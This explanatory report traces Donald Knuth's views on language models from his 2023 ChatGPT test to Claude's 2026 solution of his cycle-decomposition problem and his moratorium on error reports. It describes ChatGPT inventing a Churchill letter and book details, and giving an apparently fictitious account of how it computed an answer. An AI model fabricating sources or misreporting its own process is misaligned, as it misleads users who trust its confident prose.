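# Donald Knuth's changing view of language models in mathematics, 2023 to 2026

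## What did Knuth conclude from testing ChatGPT in 2023?

Donald Knuth, born in Milwaukee in 1938, is an American computer scientist and professor emeritus at Stanford University. He began *The Art of Computer Programming* (TAOCP), a reference work on algorithms, in 1962 and has not finished it. It started as a commission for a book on compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run. In *The Dawn of Rigour in the Art of Programming*, a profile and interview in the mathematics magazine *Bhāvanā*, Sengupta and Rao describe how the plan grew from one book of twelve chapters to five volumes. Knuth received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, in 1974.

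Knuth checks details himself and assumes that he still gets some wrong. In *Recent News*, the news page of his website, Knuth (2023) remarked that nobody had reported errors in several of his hardest exercises, and inferred that nobody had read them closely enough. He asked readers to write to him if they had gone through one and believed every detail. The first reader to find a mistake in one of his books traditionally earns a credit of $2.56, though Knuth (2026), in *Recent News*, temporarily halted error reports after AI had increased their number.

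A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and mathematical argument. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let anyone hold a typed conversation with one. Knuth tried it in April 2023 and wrote down what he thought. Three years later, after a newer model had solved a problem of his, he wrote that he would have to "revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Those opinions date from slightly before ChatGPT's release.

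### A doubt about discrete mathematics

In the *Bhāvanā* interview, published in January 2023, Knuth answered each of the forty questions in exactly 280 characters, the length of a tweet. Asked whether TAOCP would cover artificial intelligence and machine learning, he replied that others could write about them far better. The interviewers, Sengupta and Rao, then quoted the mathematician David Mumford, a former sceptic of deep learning, and asked whether machines would come to lead humans in intellectual work. Knuth shared Mumford's earlier scepticism and said he did not believe that machine learning "can find discrete things like orthogonal Latin squares".

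A Latin square is a grid in which every row and every column contains each symbol exactly once. Two such squares are orthogonal if, when one is laid on top of the other, no pair of symbols occurs twice. Knuth knew the example from his student days, when he worked on such squares with R. C. Bose, one of three mathematicians who refuted a famous conjecture of Euler's on the subject. He also worried that nobody can understand how deep neural networks reach their conclusions. He was more positive about language, where machine learning seemed to him to have made even the ambiguities of Sanskrit manageable, given enough data.

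Knuth probably wrote these answers some time before they were published. In his own text of the answers, he mentions a talk on the "Tchoukaillon array" that he gave to a seminar "in January", and the Rutgers University notice for Knuth (2022), *Tchoukaillon numbers*, dates that talk to 27 January 2022. If he wrote the answers later that year, as seems likely, he was judging machine learning before ChatGPT existed.

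### Twenty questions, one run

The test of 7 April 2023 grew out of a correspondence with Stephen Wolfram, the physicist whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica. Knuth wrote twenty questions, settling their wording before he had any idea of the answers, and a graduate student entered them on the public ChatGPT site. Knuth sent Wolfram the results with his own commentary, then posted the account online when friends asked for it, leaving the questions and answers unedited. Knuth (2023) doesn't name the model version, but it mentions a paper on GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model. Knuth understood that GPT-4 did even better than the system the student could use, so the answers came from a weaker model.

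Knuth told Wolfram that he wanted to see the form of the answers; he did not want to know the answers themselves. Most of the questions test different skills, such as recalling trivia or writing a recipe, a sonnet that is also a haiku, a sentence made only of five-letter words, or an essay without the word "the". Several contain a trap. One question came from Knuth's father. In 1968, before a trip to Japan, he had asked the early chatbot ELIZA where and when the sun would be directly overhead there, and was disappointed to get the reply "Why do you ask?"

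Only one of Knuth's questions required real mathematics, and two others asked for the most beautiful and the ugliest algorithm. Each question was asked once. The test was enough to show what kinds of mistakes ChatGPT could make, but far too small to measure how well it reasoned.

### Four answers that failed

Knuth's mathematical question was why Mathematica gives the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]. The binomial coefficient C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k things from n, and equals n!/(k!(n − k)!) when k is between 0 and n. This count has no meaning when n and k are both −1, so the value of C(−1, −1) is a convention that depends on which law of the ordinary coefficients one wants to keep.

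Knuth's convention sets C(n, k) to zero whenever k is negative. This preserves the addition rule behind Pascal's triangle, C(n, k) = C(n − 1, k − 1) + C(n − 1, k). When n = k = 0, the rule becomes 1 = C(−1, −1) + C(−1, 0). C(−1, 0) is 1 because there is always one way to choose nothing, so C(−1, −1) must be 0. Mathematica instead preserves the symmetry C(n, k) = C(n, n − k), which holds for ordinary numbers because choosing what to take also determines what to leave. By symmetry, C(−1, −1) equals C(−1, 0), which is 1. The addition rule then fails when n = k = 0, since it would require 1 = 1 + 1.

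ChatGPT got the values backwards. It said that Mathematica gives 0 and that this is incorrect, but Mathematica returns 1, and 0 is the value that, by Knuth's account, everyone who works with binomial coefficients has accepted for more than fifty years. ChatGPT also concluded that the true value is undefined, based on the calculation (−1)!/(−1 − (−1))! = 1/0. This calculation omits k! from the denominator, treats (−1)! as 1 although it is undefined, and treats 0! as 0 although it is 1. Knuth wrote that ChatGPT had "fouled up beautifully", and in marvelous English prose. His question was loaded, because Mathematica's value is wrong only under his convention, and a good answer would have explained both conventions.

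When asked how many chapters are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, ChatGPT gave 51 and an epilogue, in three parts called "The Haj", "Exile" and "Return", with 18, 17 and 16 chapters. The numbers add up, so the answer looks copied from a table of contents. The book itself, by Knuth's count, has a prelude and 77 chapters, with no epilogue. His note mistakenly refers to four parts but lists five, of 20, 16, 10, 17 and 14 chapters, which do add up to 77. He was struck by how "the confident tone lends credibility to all of that made-up nonsense", and thought a reader who did not know the novel would find it almost impossible to doubt.

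ChatGPT's answer about Winston Churchill's opinion of Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker, began sensibly by acknowledging that the question can't be settled definitively. It then quoted a 1941 letter to the War Cabinet in which Churchill supposedly called the codebreaking at Bletchley Park "the secret weapon that will win the war". Knuth believed the letter was a total fabrication. According to the historical record, Churchill was introduced to Turing on a visit in September 1941, and Turing and three colleagues wrote to Churchill that October. Knuth had just read a *Washington Post* story about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment scandal and citing a nonexistent newspaper article as its source. He asked, "How does one train an AI to make up such convincing lies?"

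In his fourth question, Knuth asked whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday. ChatGPT replied that markets are hard to forecast and advised consulting a financial advisor. Knuth called the answer "Bad." It contained nothing invented, but it failed to mention that the exchange is closed on Saturdays.

### What he admired

Knuth praised the responses at least as strongly as he criticized them. He called them "extremely impressive", "sometimes astonishingly so", and rated the writing above 99% of the copy people write. The poem was neither a sonnet nor a haiku, and it had twelve lines despite mentioning fourteen, but most of its lines scanned, and he found the term "sonnet-haiku" brilliant. In the sentence that was supposed to use only five-letter words, five of the eight words had five letters, which he thought was better than most people could do. He also liked the deliberately ungrammatical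 sentence and the answer on whether Donald Trump eats betel nuts, and he was half tempted by the recipe for blueberry granola wonton cups.

Knuth was grading the form of the answers, as he had said he would, so an answer could do well even if it was false. ChatGPT's answer to the question about the sun was Kagoshima, at solar noon. Knuth did not remember enough physics to check this, so his correspondent Peter Weigel did. The sun is never overhead north of latitude 23.5 degrees, Kagoshima is well north of that, and a metre-long stick there would cast a shadow of about 14 centimetres even at midsummer. Knuth's next question was "Why did you say that?", and ChatGPT described entering the date and place into a solar calculator. He passed this reply "with flying colors" because the program had worked out what "you" and "that" referred to. No sound calculator could have given that result, so the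 explanation was very likely as fictitious as the Churchill letter, but Knuth did not mention this.

### Whether it was a dismissal

At the end of his letter to Wolfram, Knuth acknowledged that studying "how to fake it" leads to plenty of insightful subproblems. He also said that a column by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, in the April 2023 *Communications of the ACM* "brilliantly describes the terrifying consequences of these developments". Knuth said he would continue to leave such research to others and spend his own time on concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy", and he hoped Wolfram would do the same. He considered the topic too important to ignore completely, "but it's emphatically not for me", and asked Wolfram to reply only about binomial coefficients.

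Knuth's decision to leave the subject to others was mostly about how an 85-year-old author with unfinished volumes should spend his time, and he had already told *Bhāvanā* the same thing. His assessment of ChatGPT was mixed. He wrote that it was definitely not like a Markov model, a simple text generator that predicts the next word from the last few, but he called its answer about ugly algorithms a case of "surface-only understanding of buzzwords". He also observed that novelists had imagined superintelligent machines for decades without realizing that machines "0.01% intelligent (say)", open to millions of people at almost no cost, would come first. He offered the figure loosely, but it suggests that he did not think ChatGPT was very intelligent.

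Knuth did not predict in the letter what such programs would never do. His remark about Latin squares comes closest to a forecast, but it concerned machine learning in general. The word "dismissal" fairly describes his lack of interest in the research, but not his opinion of the results.

Knuth also readily acknowledged an improvement. In early May he asked Wolfram how to use the ^^ operator in Wolfram's programming language to define a function that converts a hexadecimal (base-16) string such as "2b" into the number it represents, in this case 2 × 16 + 11, or 43. He added that maybe he should have asked ChatGPT. Wolfram suggested a built-in function that does the conversion without ^^. Later that day Wolfram gave Knuth's exact question to GPT-4, which produced one line of code that used ^^ as Knuth had asked, adding "16^^" to the front of the string and evaluating the result. In a postscript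 to the file, Knuth wrote that, provided Wolfram "wasn't playing games with me", GPT-4 had given "the best possible answer" and had somehow identified which language he meant, although he had not named it.

### The same questions again, and a thin record

By the end of that month, a GitHub user had put all twenty questions to GPT-4. In the results, posted as *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4* (Jessime, 2023), GPT-4 answered that exchanges do not normally trade at weekends and that the sun could not be directly overhead in Japan on July 4. It wrote an essay that avoids "the", and its sentence of five-letter words was wrong only in the last word, which was one letter off. GPT-4 is unlikely to have been trained on Knuth's file, since its answers give September 2021 as the end of its training data.

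GPT-4's answers still contained invented facts. It gave *The Haj* eight chapters, which was further from the correct 77 than the earlier answer. The Churchill answer said that no detailed remarks about Turing are on record, but two paragraphs later it attributed to Churchill the view that Turing had made the single biggest contribution to victory. On the binomial question, GPT-4 correctly stated Mathematica's value but explained it wrongly, saying that the limit is 1 when n and k approach −1 independently. The limit actually depends on the path. It is 1 if n and k move together and 0 if k stays at −1 while n moves, which is why two conventions can exist. In August 2025 a commenter in b-man's thread *Knuth on ChatGPT (2023)* posted an answer from ChatGPT 5 Pro that gave the symmetry rule correctly. Knuth's file had been public for two years by then, so the question may have been in the training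 data.

There is very little written record of Knuth's own views on language models between May 2023 and mid-February 2026. Knuth (2024), in *Recent News*, did not mention them. He took open questions from audiences twice that year, in August for a Latin American computing conference and in October for one on writing systems, and the recordings may include a remark or two on the subject. Knuth (2025), in *Recent News*, used the heading "Some Generative AI" to thank a reader for a "delightful image" of dancing lynx, a pun on "dancing links", one of his algorithmic techniques. Science and Technology Daily's profile *Master of Algorithms, A Humble Pioneer* (2025), published that February, describes him as interested in the state of AI, but its only evidence is his 2023 ChatGPT test, which it misdates to 2022. It also quotes him as worrying that people might give his opinions more weight than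 they deserve.

Knuth was due to hold another open question session at the Gathering for Gardner, a meeting on recreational mathematics in San Francisco, between 18 and 22 February 2026. His news page lists the session but not the questions asked. The same page links to his account of the problem solved later that month, under the headline "'AI' greatly surprised me for the first time". He had used the words "astonishingly" and "amazing" freely in 2023, but evidently did not count those occasions as great surprises.

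## How did Claude solve a problem that had held Knuth up for weeks?

The problem came from the part of TAOCP that Knuth was writing at the time, on Hamiltonian paths and cycles. Knuth (2026) told the story in a short note, *Claude’s Cycles*, dated 28 February and then revised several times (this report cites the revision of 16 March 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, solved the problem in a setting where it could write programs, run them and read the results.

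### The problem

A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by one-way links, called arcs. A directed Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the arcs that visits every vertex exactly once. It is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician W. R. Hamilton, but such routes are much older. In *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles*, a draft of the TAOCP section, Knuth (2025) traces one kind, the closed knight's tour, to a book from the year 842. In this tour, a chess knight visits all 64 squares and returns to where it began.

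Knuth's graph is a cubic grid of m³ vertices, each labelled by a triple (i, j, k) of whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three arcs leave each vertex, and each arc raises a different coordinate by 1, wrapping from m − 1 to 0. The graph therefore has 3m³ arcs. A directed Hamiltonian cycle follows arcs through every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, so it uses m³ of them. Knuth wanted a general rule for dividing all the arcs into three such cycles, called a decomposition, for every m above 2.

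One tour is easy to find. Volume 4A of TAOCP already contains one, and Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, cites an older theorem of Curran and Witte that guarantees one in a much larger family of graphs. The difficulty is that the remaining arcs must form exactly two more full tours, but they usually break up into shorter loops.

Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that there is no solution for m = 2. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (Park, 2026) reports that the graph for m = 2 has only twelve directed Hamiltonian cycles, and that any three of them include two that share an arc. Knuth had solved m = 3 himself and asked for a generalization in the answer to one of his exercises. His friend Filip Stappers then found solutions by computer experiment for every m from 4 to 16. These made it very likely that decompositions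 exist for all larger m too, but they did not provide a general rule, which Knuth had been looking for for several weeks.

### Thirty-one explorations

Stappers had the idea of asking Claude. He gave it the problem in Knuth's exact words and told it to update a log file immediately after every program it ran. Claude numbered its attempts as "explorations", and Knuth used them to recount the session.

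Claude began by restating the problem. At each vertex there are six ways to assign the three outgoing arcs to the three cycles, one arc each. Choosing one of these ways at every vertex determines the next step of every cycle, and the choices solve the problem if each cycle runs through all m³ vertices. Claude first tried simple formulas for making the choice, linear or quadratic in i, j and k, but none worked. It then tried brute force for m = 3, but six choices at each of 27 vertices give 6²⁷ combinations, about 10²¹, and the search was too slow.

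The next attempts started from a regular zigzag that Claude called a "serpentine". In an m × m grid, this route raises the first coordinate m − 1 times, raises the second once, and repeats. At least for m = 3, the case Claude reported, the unused arcs form a second full tour, which solves the two-dimensional problem. In three dimensions, the serpentine is the tour already printed in Volume 4A. Claude removed it from the graph and tried unsuccessfully to split what remained.

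In exploration 15, Claude had its most important idea, which was to sort the vertices into layers according to s = (i + j + k) mod m. Every arc raises one coordinate by 1, so it leads from layer s to layer s + 1, or from layer m − 1 back to layer 0. A route therefore returns to layer 0 every m steps. To check whether it visits all m³ vertices, it is enough to check whether it visits all m² vertices in layer 0. Park later based a complete proof on the same reduction.

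The layers didn't lead to a rule at first. Letting the choice depend on s alone failed. In exploration 18, Claude found a decomposition for m = 3 in a tenth of a second by systematic search. In exploration 20, it used simulated annealing, a randomised search that makes small changes to a trial solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Claude ran this on a larger scale and obtained solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8, but they had no pattern it could extend. After exploration 25, it concluded that annealing "cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

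Exploration 27 came close to a solution. Claude took the three-dimensional serpentine as one cycle and rotated the roles of the coordinates to get two others. All three were Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9, but they used some of the same arcs at 3(m − 1) of the vertices (24 of the 729 vertices when m = 9). Two explorations later, Claude had shown that no repair of the kind it was attempting could remove these conflicts.

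Random search had failed to give a general construction, but Claude then went back to a solution that annealing had produced in exploration 20. It noticed for the first time that the choice at each vertex depended only on j in layer 0 and only on i in layers 1 and 2. In exploration 31, about an hour after the session began, Claude turned this pattern into a Python program that produced correct decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

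### The rule, worked for m = 3

Knuth simplified Claude's program and rewrote it in C. The construction fits in six lines, which give the coordinate that each cycle raises when it leaves a vertex.

| Where the vertex lies | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 and j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0, any other j | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m − 1 and i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
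| 0 < s < m − 1, any other i | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 and i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1, any other i | j | k | i |

Each line of the table contains i, j and k once, so no two of the three cycles share an arc, and together they use every arc. The remaining step is to prove that each cycle is one long tour rather than several short ones.

With m = 3, the first cycle can be followed from the vertex (0, 2, 2), which Knuth writes as 022. Its coordinates add up to 4, so s = 1. Since s is neither 0 nor 2, and i is not 2, the rule raises j, which wraps from 2 to 0. This leads to 002, where s = 2 and i = 0, so the rule raises k and the route reaches 000. There s = 0 and j is not 2, so k goes up again, to 001. The route continues through 011, 012, 010 and 020 to 021, by which point it has visited all nine vertices that begin with 0. At 021, s = 0 and j = 2, so the rule raises i for the first time.

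The next nine vertices all begin with 1, starting at 121 and ending at 120. The nine after that begin with 2, starting at 220 and ending at 222. At 222, j = 2, and the coordinates add up to 6, so s = 0. The rule therefore increases i, which wraps around from 2 to 0, and the route returns to 022 after 27 steps.

### Why m has to be odd

Knuth's proof for the first cycle generalizes this example. The coordinate i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so the route goes through the values of i one at a time. Each value has m² vertices, m of them in layer 0, and the route passes through layer 0 once every m steps. If it visits all m layer-0 vertices before i changes, it has made m passes of m steps each without repeating a vertex, so it has visited all m².

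Suppose i = 0. On each pass, the route raises k in layer 0, raises j in the next m − 2 layers, and raises k again in layer m − 1, so k has gone up by 2 each time the route returns to layer 0. In layer 0, k starts at 3, and the route moves on to i = 1 when k reaches 1, because j is then m − 1. For m = 5, k takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, which are all the possible values. The same happens for every odd m, because steps of 2 around a circle with an odd number of places land on every place before repeating.

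When m is even, they land on only half of the values. For m = 4, they land on only 3 and 1, so the route leaves the vertices with i = 0 after visiting 8 of the 16. It closes after 56 steps instead of 64, and the 8 vertices it missed form a separate small loop.

For all other values of i, each pass changes j by 1, so j takes every value whether m is odd or even. The pass lowers j when i is strictly between 0 and m − 1 and raises it when i = m − 1. Knuth proved in an appendix that the other two cycles are Hamiltonian. They also need an odd m, because i moves in steps of 2 at some stage in each.

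### One of 760 solutions

After proving the construction correct, Knuth asked how special it was. He called a decomposition "Claude-like" if the choice at each vertex depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or something in between. For m = 3 the only value in between is 1, so a Claude-like rule is determined by its choices on the 27-vertex graph. The rule extends to larger m by treating all the in-between values alike.

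This let Knuth settle the question for all odd m by counting cases for m = 3. The graph for m = 3 has 27 vertices and 11,502 directed Hamiltonian cycles. When stretched in this way, 996 of those cycles remain Hamiltonian for both m = 5 and m = 7, and they work for every odd m. The graph has 4,554 decompositions, of which 760 use only cycles from the 996. So exactly 760 Claude-like decompositions are valid for all odd m above 1. Knuth looked at several to see whether Claude had missed a nicer one, and found none he preferred. But in March an anonymous correspondent sent him a rule that is simpler to compute, which turned out to be number 369 of the 760.

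About one in six of the decompositions for m = 3 extends to every odd m, and Knuth already had a decomposition for m = 3. Anyone who had thought of sorting the vertices by s and treating the in-between values alike could therefore have tried small solutions one after another and expected to succeed fairly soon. The hard part was coming up with that family of rules, and Knuth credited Claude with this when he wrote that it had found one of the hundreds of solutions "by deducing where to look".

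### Who did what

Claude found the construction for odd m, including the division into layers it depends on. Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, an entry in a collection of problems written out for proof assistants, also credits Claude with the construction. Claude's evidence for the rule was that the program succeeded for five values of m. It didn't prove that the rule works for every odd m.

Stappers chose the question and kept the session going. He had to restart it when Claude stopped on random errors, which lost some earlier search results. He also had to remind Claude after every two or three test programs to document its progress. The only coaching Knuth describes for the odd case is about this record-keeping, with no mathematical hints. Before sending Knuth the news, Stappers ran the finished program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it gave a perfect decomposition each time.

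Knuth posed the problem and supplied the proof and the count of 760. Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, formalized his proof and posted the result by 4 March. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, so the correctness of the construction no longer depends on people checking Knuth's argument themselves. Knuth was glad of the check, "because I've been getting more errorprone lately". For example, the appendix in his 6 March revision still had a range for s ending at m + 1 instead of m − 1. The slip never affected the program, and he had corrected it by 16 March.

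Claude solved the problem only for odd values of m. Knuth had asked for every m above 2, though he wrote in his opening sentence that Claude had solved the problem. Stappers asked Claude to continue with the even values, but after a while it got stuck, and he told Knuth that in the end it could no longer even write and run its test programs correctly. Stappers tried again for about four hours on 2 March. Claude made some progress, and once he had suggested a solver from Google's open-source toolkit, it could find solutions for individual values of m within seconds, but it still had no general construction. Other people working with other models settled the even case within days.

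Even values of m are harder for at least one natural method. The method starts by having each cycle always raise the same coordinate, which gives many short loops, and then joins the loops by exchanging arcs between two of the cycles at a time. Park needed only five exchanges to reach a decomposition for odd m, but he proved that no number of exchanges is enough for even m, because every exchange preserves a quantity that equals +1 at the start and would have to be −1 at the end.

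### "Shock! Shock!"

Those are the first words of the note. Knuth had learned of the solution the day before, and his first reaction was mostly delight. He called it a joy both to learn that his conjecture had a nice solution and to celebrate "this dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". All of this was already in the 2 March revision, when Knuth still listed the even case as open and his proof had not been checked by machine.

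Knuth admired the way Claude had worked as well as the result. He called its plan of attack "quite admirable" and was particularly impressed by exploration 3. There Claude recognized the graph as a Cayley digraph, a standard object in algebra whose arcs all come from a few fixed steps, and then described the serpentine in symbols for general m. He also pointed out that Claude had written one of its patterns down wrongly, and that it claimed to be looking only at m = 3 when its formula covered every m. Overall, he called the work "definitely an impressive success story". He thought the spirit of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was probably proud to have his name associated with it, and ended with "Hats off to Claude!"

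Knuth was much less specific about his earlier views. He said he would have to revise them "one of these days" but didn't say which ones. The result bears most directly on his doubt about orthogonal Latin squares, since a decomposition of this graph is a similar discrete object, but he didn't mention that earlier remark.

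## What did Knuth say and do after March 2026, and which reservations did he keep?

The even case was still open when Knuth first published his note on Claude's solution, and it stayed open for about a week. In the revision of 6 March, Knuth wrote that the problem for even m was "no longer in doubt". Nearly all of the new material came from other people's conversations with language models.

### The even case

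Claude itself did not find a general rule for even m. Stappers spent four more hours with it on 2 March and ended up with a program that set up part of a layered rule, similar to the one for odd m, and then ran a search to repair whatever failed. He told Knuth that Claude had spent the last part of the session speeding up the search instead of looking for a construction. A faster search finds solutions for more individual values of m, but Knuth had asked for one rule that covers them all.

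The first general rule came from GPT-5.3-codex, an OpenAI model specialised in coding. On 4 March Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, sent him a program written by the model that produces a decomposition for even m from 8 upwards. Stappers's searches had already dealt with m = 4 and m = 6. Ho had tested the program for every even m up to 200 and for some random even values between 400 and 2000. At m = 2000 the graph has 8 billion vertices, and Knuth's reaction was "Wow". But the pattern was much more complicated than Claude's, and Ho expected a proof by hand to be "far more chaotic".

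Ho then gave the job to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released. In a few lines, he asked for a rigorous proof that the program he had chosen always gives three cycles of length m³, some insight into why it works, and simpler constructions if there were any. He also linked to Knuth's note, which contains a worked proof of the odd case. The model produced a 14-page paper that Knuth called "beautifully formatted and apparently flawless", and Ho said he had not needed to edit it.

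Knuth does not say whether he checked all 14 pages, and "apparently" suggests that he was hedging. The existence of a decomposition doesn't depend on that paper, because Park proved it independently in March for every m from 3 up, with a version in Lean. For even m, where exchanging arcs cannot work, Park wrote a new rule for the three lowest layers and left the others unchanged. Park handled m = 4 separately, with a printed table of the choice at each of the 64 vertices.

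Keston Aquino-Michaels sent Knuth a construction for even m that was considerably simpler than the one in Ho's program, and another for odd m. He had worked with two language-model agents, GPT and Claude, which shared data. Knuth thought the agents had complementary skills. He was most pleased with the accompanying paper's analysis of how the collaboration had worked, which he thought could matter for how people attack new problems. Aquino-Michaels also found a relevant earlier paper that Knuth had missed.

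### A simpler rule for odd m

The 6 March revision names Maximilian Reitbauer as the finder of rule number 369, which is simpler to compute than Claude's. His first cycle raises i, the second raises j and the third raises k in every layer except 0 and m − 1, where the choice depends only on j.

The rule is short enough to check directly. In layer 0 the first cycle raises k if j = m − 1 and raises i otherwise, and in layer m − 1 it always raises j. Each pass through the layers moves j up by 1, while k moves up by 1 once every m passes. The route takes m × m passes of m steps each before it repeats, visiting all m³ vertices. The third cycle works in much the same way, and neither argument requires m to be odd. The rule fails for even m because the second cycle raises j only in the m − 2 middle layers, so j drops by 2 modulo m on each pass and misses half of its possible values.

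Reitbauer told Knuth on 6 March that he had worked out his proof by copying messages between two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth said that he would have found the rule himself if he had looked carefully at all 760 solutions.

### From three dimensions to any number

Work on the problem continued after Knuth had finished with it. The same question can be asked in any number of dimensions d, on a grid that wraps around at its edges, called a torus. Each vertex then has d arcs leaving it, and the task is to divide all the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. Park solved the five-dimensional problem for odd m in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus* (2026), and the seven-dimensional problem for odd m in May in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (2026). A proof for odd m in every dimension came later that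 month. By 17 September Park had proved that a decomposition exists whenever m is at least 3 and d is at least 2, and this theorem also has a version in Lean.

Park's general method builds the grid one dimension at a time. It begins with a single ring of m vertices, in which d parallel arcs lead from each vertex to the next, one for each cycle. Splitting a bundle of parallel arcs into two directions adds a coordinate, and after d − 1 splits every direction has one arc. At each split, a cycle raises the new coordinate at only some of its steps. It remains a single cycle exactly when the number of these steps in a full tour shares no factor greater than 1 with m.

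For odd m, Park showed that one can always choose the steps so that this number is 1 or 2 more or less than a multiple of m, which is safe because an odd m shares no factor with 1 or 2. For even m, the number has to be odd, and parity is again an obstacle. When m is even and d is odd and at least 7, Park's proof keeps one extra loop through all the splits and removes it at the end.

In the paper's disclosure, Park writes that generative AI "contributed extensively" to the proofs, the calculations, the Lean code and the writing. Park used GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Codex for the odd case, and GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra for the even case. Park chose the direction and the proof strategy, reviewed the mathematics and takes sole responsibility for the result. Park's role was larger than the human role Ho describes for the 14-page proof, but Park's theorem is also much more general.

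### Old problems and an old bug

On his news page, Knuth announced several other results that people had obtained with language models. The one with the longest history concerns self-stabilization, an idea the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1974. Dijkstra considered processors that can each see only the states of their neighbours, and looked for rules that return the system to orderly operation from any starting state. In 1985, Knuth and a class of first-year graduate students tried to do this with fewer states per processor. They failed, and he remembers it as the toughest of the fifty or so problems he set in that seminar.

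In March 2026 Aquino-Michaels found exact solutions for up to 6 processors and improved the upper and lower bounds for up to 10. Knuth attributes the progress to language models working as research agents, modern SMT solvers (programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), Lean's library of formalized mathematics, and computing power that nobody could have imagined in 1985. He credits Aquino-Michaels and doesn't say which part the models did. Solvers are very good at settling small finite cases, so this result is probably weaker evidence about language models than the even case.

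Knuth divided the credit differently for *Signed Skeletons*, a note he wrote in 2020 in memory of the mathematician John H. Conway. In May 2026, under the heading "And three more 'AI' surprises", he reported that GPT-5.4 had discovered three surprising improvements to it, with coaching from Stappers and Tomas Rokicki. His brief announcement doesn't describe the coaching, which could have ranged from reminders to keep notes, as in Claude's first session, to mathematical hints. Rokicki also improved Knuth's interactive polyhedron viewer and, in Knuth's word, "claims" that GPT-5.4 helped a lot.

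An undated item on the same page reports that Soojin Nam, a friend of Knuth's in Korea, found a serious bug in Knuth's program SPIDERS with Claude's help and told him how to fix it. The program, which Knuth put online around 2001, takes a set of items, some of which depend on others, and lists every selection that includes everything its members depend on. He meant it as an especially instructive example of how to handle trees and recursion. Knuth now believes that SPIDERS "works correctly at last". He doesn't say whether Claude or Nam spotted the bug first, or who worked out the fix.

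### The halt to error reports

Knuth was grateful for SPIDERS, a single report from a friend, but by late November he was getting far more reports than he could read. The first heading on his news page is now "Help, I'm drowning!" It leads to *Moratorium*, where Knuth (2026) explains that he will not look at any error report submitted after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question. The list of books for which he currently welcomes reports, at the end of the notice, was empty except for a remark that he was swamped and hoped to add some soon.

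He gives three reasons. Language models have made his readers so productive that reports arrive faster than he can read them. He estimates from random sampling that the vast majority of errors reported in recent weeks duplicate earlier reports. He also wants to "take personal responsibility for getting everything right", which to him means verifying everything carefully, but "the amount of available time is now less than zero".

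Readers who run similar models over the same book tend to find the same mistakes, and they send repeats because they can't tell what others have already reported. An updated list would let them leave out the known errors before writing to Knuth, which is presumably why he made it the condition for starting again. The list wouldn't reduce the rate at which new errors arrive. Finding a mistake in one of his harder exercises used to take a reader hours, which kept the number of reports down. A model can now do much of that work, but Knuth still has to check each report himself.

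Some people read more into the halt than Knuth had written. Matias (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that Knuth had "ended" his fifty-year programme because of "LLM slop", slang for worthless machine-made text. Knuth calls the policy temporary and doesn't mention slop. He doesn't say that the reports are false, and he apologizes for having made the errors. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026) was more careful and concluded that the problem seemed to be repetition more than fabrication. That is a fair reading, although Knuth gives no figure for how many reports are correct.

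In early December, Knuth's news page still carried his old plea for readers to vouch for his hardest exercises. He takes these messages at the address for bug reports.

### The December lecture

Knuth gave his thirtieth annual Christmas lecture, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming", at Stanford on 3 December 2026, eight days after the cut-off. No earlier title on *Computer Musings*, his list of past talks going back to 1992, mentions AI. Most of those talks were about trees, cycles, puzzles and counting problems, and the 2025 Christmas lecture was about knight's tours.

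Stanford Online's announcement, *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes the new tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago", but now "amazingly helpful". According to the announcement, Knuth will describe the current state of things based on his own experience of writing new parts of TAOCP and revising the published volumes. Somebody at Stanford may have drafted the text, since it refers to him in the third person, but it puts "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks, as he usually does.

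Stanford has not yet released a public recording of the lecture, and there are few accounts of what Knuth said. The blogger hiblick (2026), who watched it, writes in *Donald Knuth, Near The End* that his gestures were "a little more tentative, a little wilder" than in earlier years. The fullest report is Faisal (2026), *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, published on a small technology site based in Pakistan. According to Faisal, error reports began arriving in large numbers around May. Single emails listed 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200, and on some days Knuth received as many as 300 reports. He spent November trying to keep up and failed. He said he only wished that humans had found these mistakes earlier.

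If Faisal is right, the models were doing more than proofreading. Some reports came with answers to research questions that Knuth had left open in his books, and he had started to collect these on his website. An AI agent also found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a repair. This would be the most interesting claim in the article, since it concerns reasoning and not just misprints, but Faisal doesn't identify the proof.

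I would be wary of leaning on the details.

Faisal writes that Knuth rebuked Wolfram in 2022 over a program that GPT had generated, but Knuth's published letter to Wolfram is from April 2023. Faisal also reports that Knuth told the audience that, like most people, he felt the world shift under his feet in December 2025. That fits the announcement's "unreliable a year ago" reasonably well, but on Knuth's own news page the first great surprise is the Claude result of February 2026. He may have been describing the general mood in December and his own experience in February.

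### What he held back

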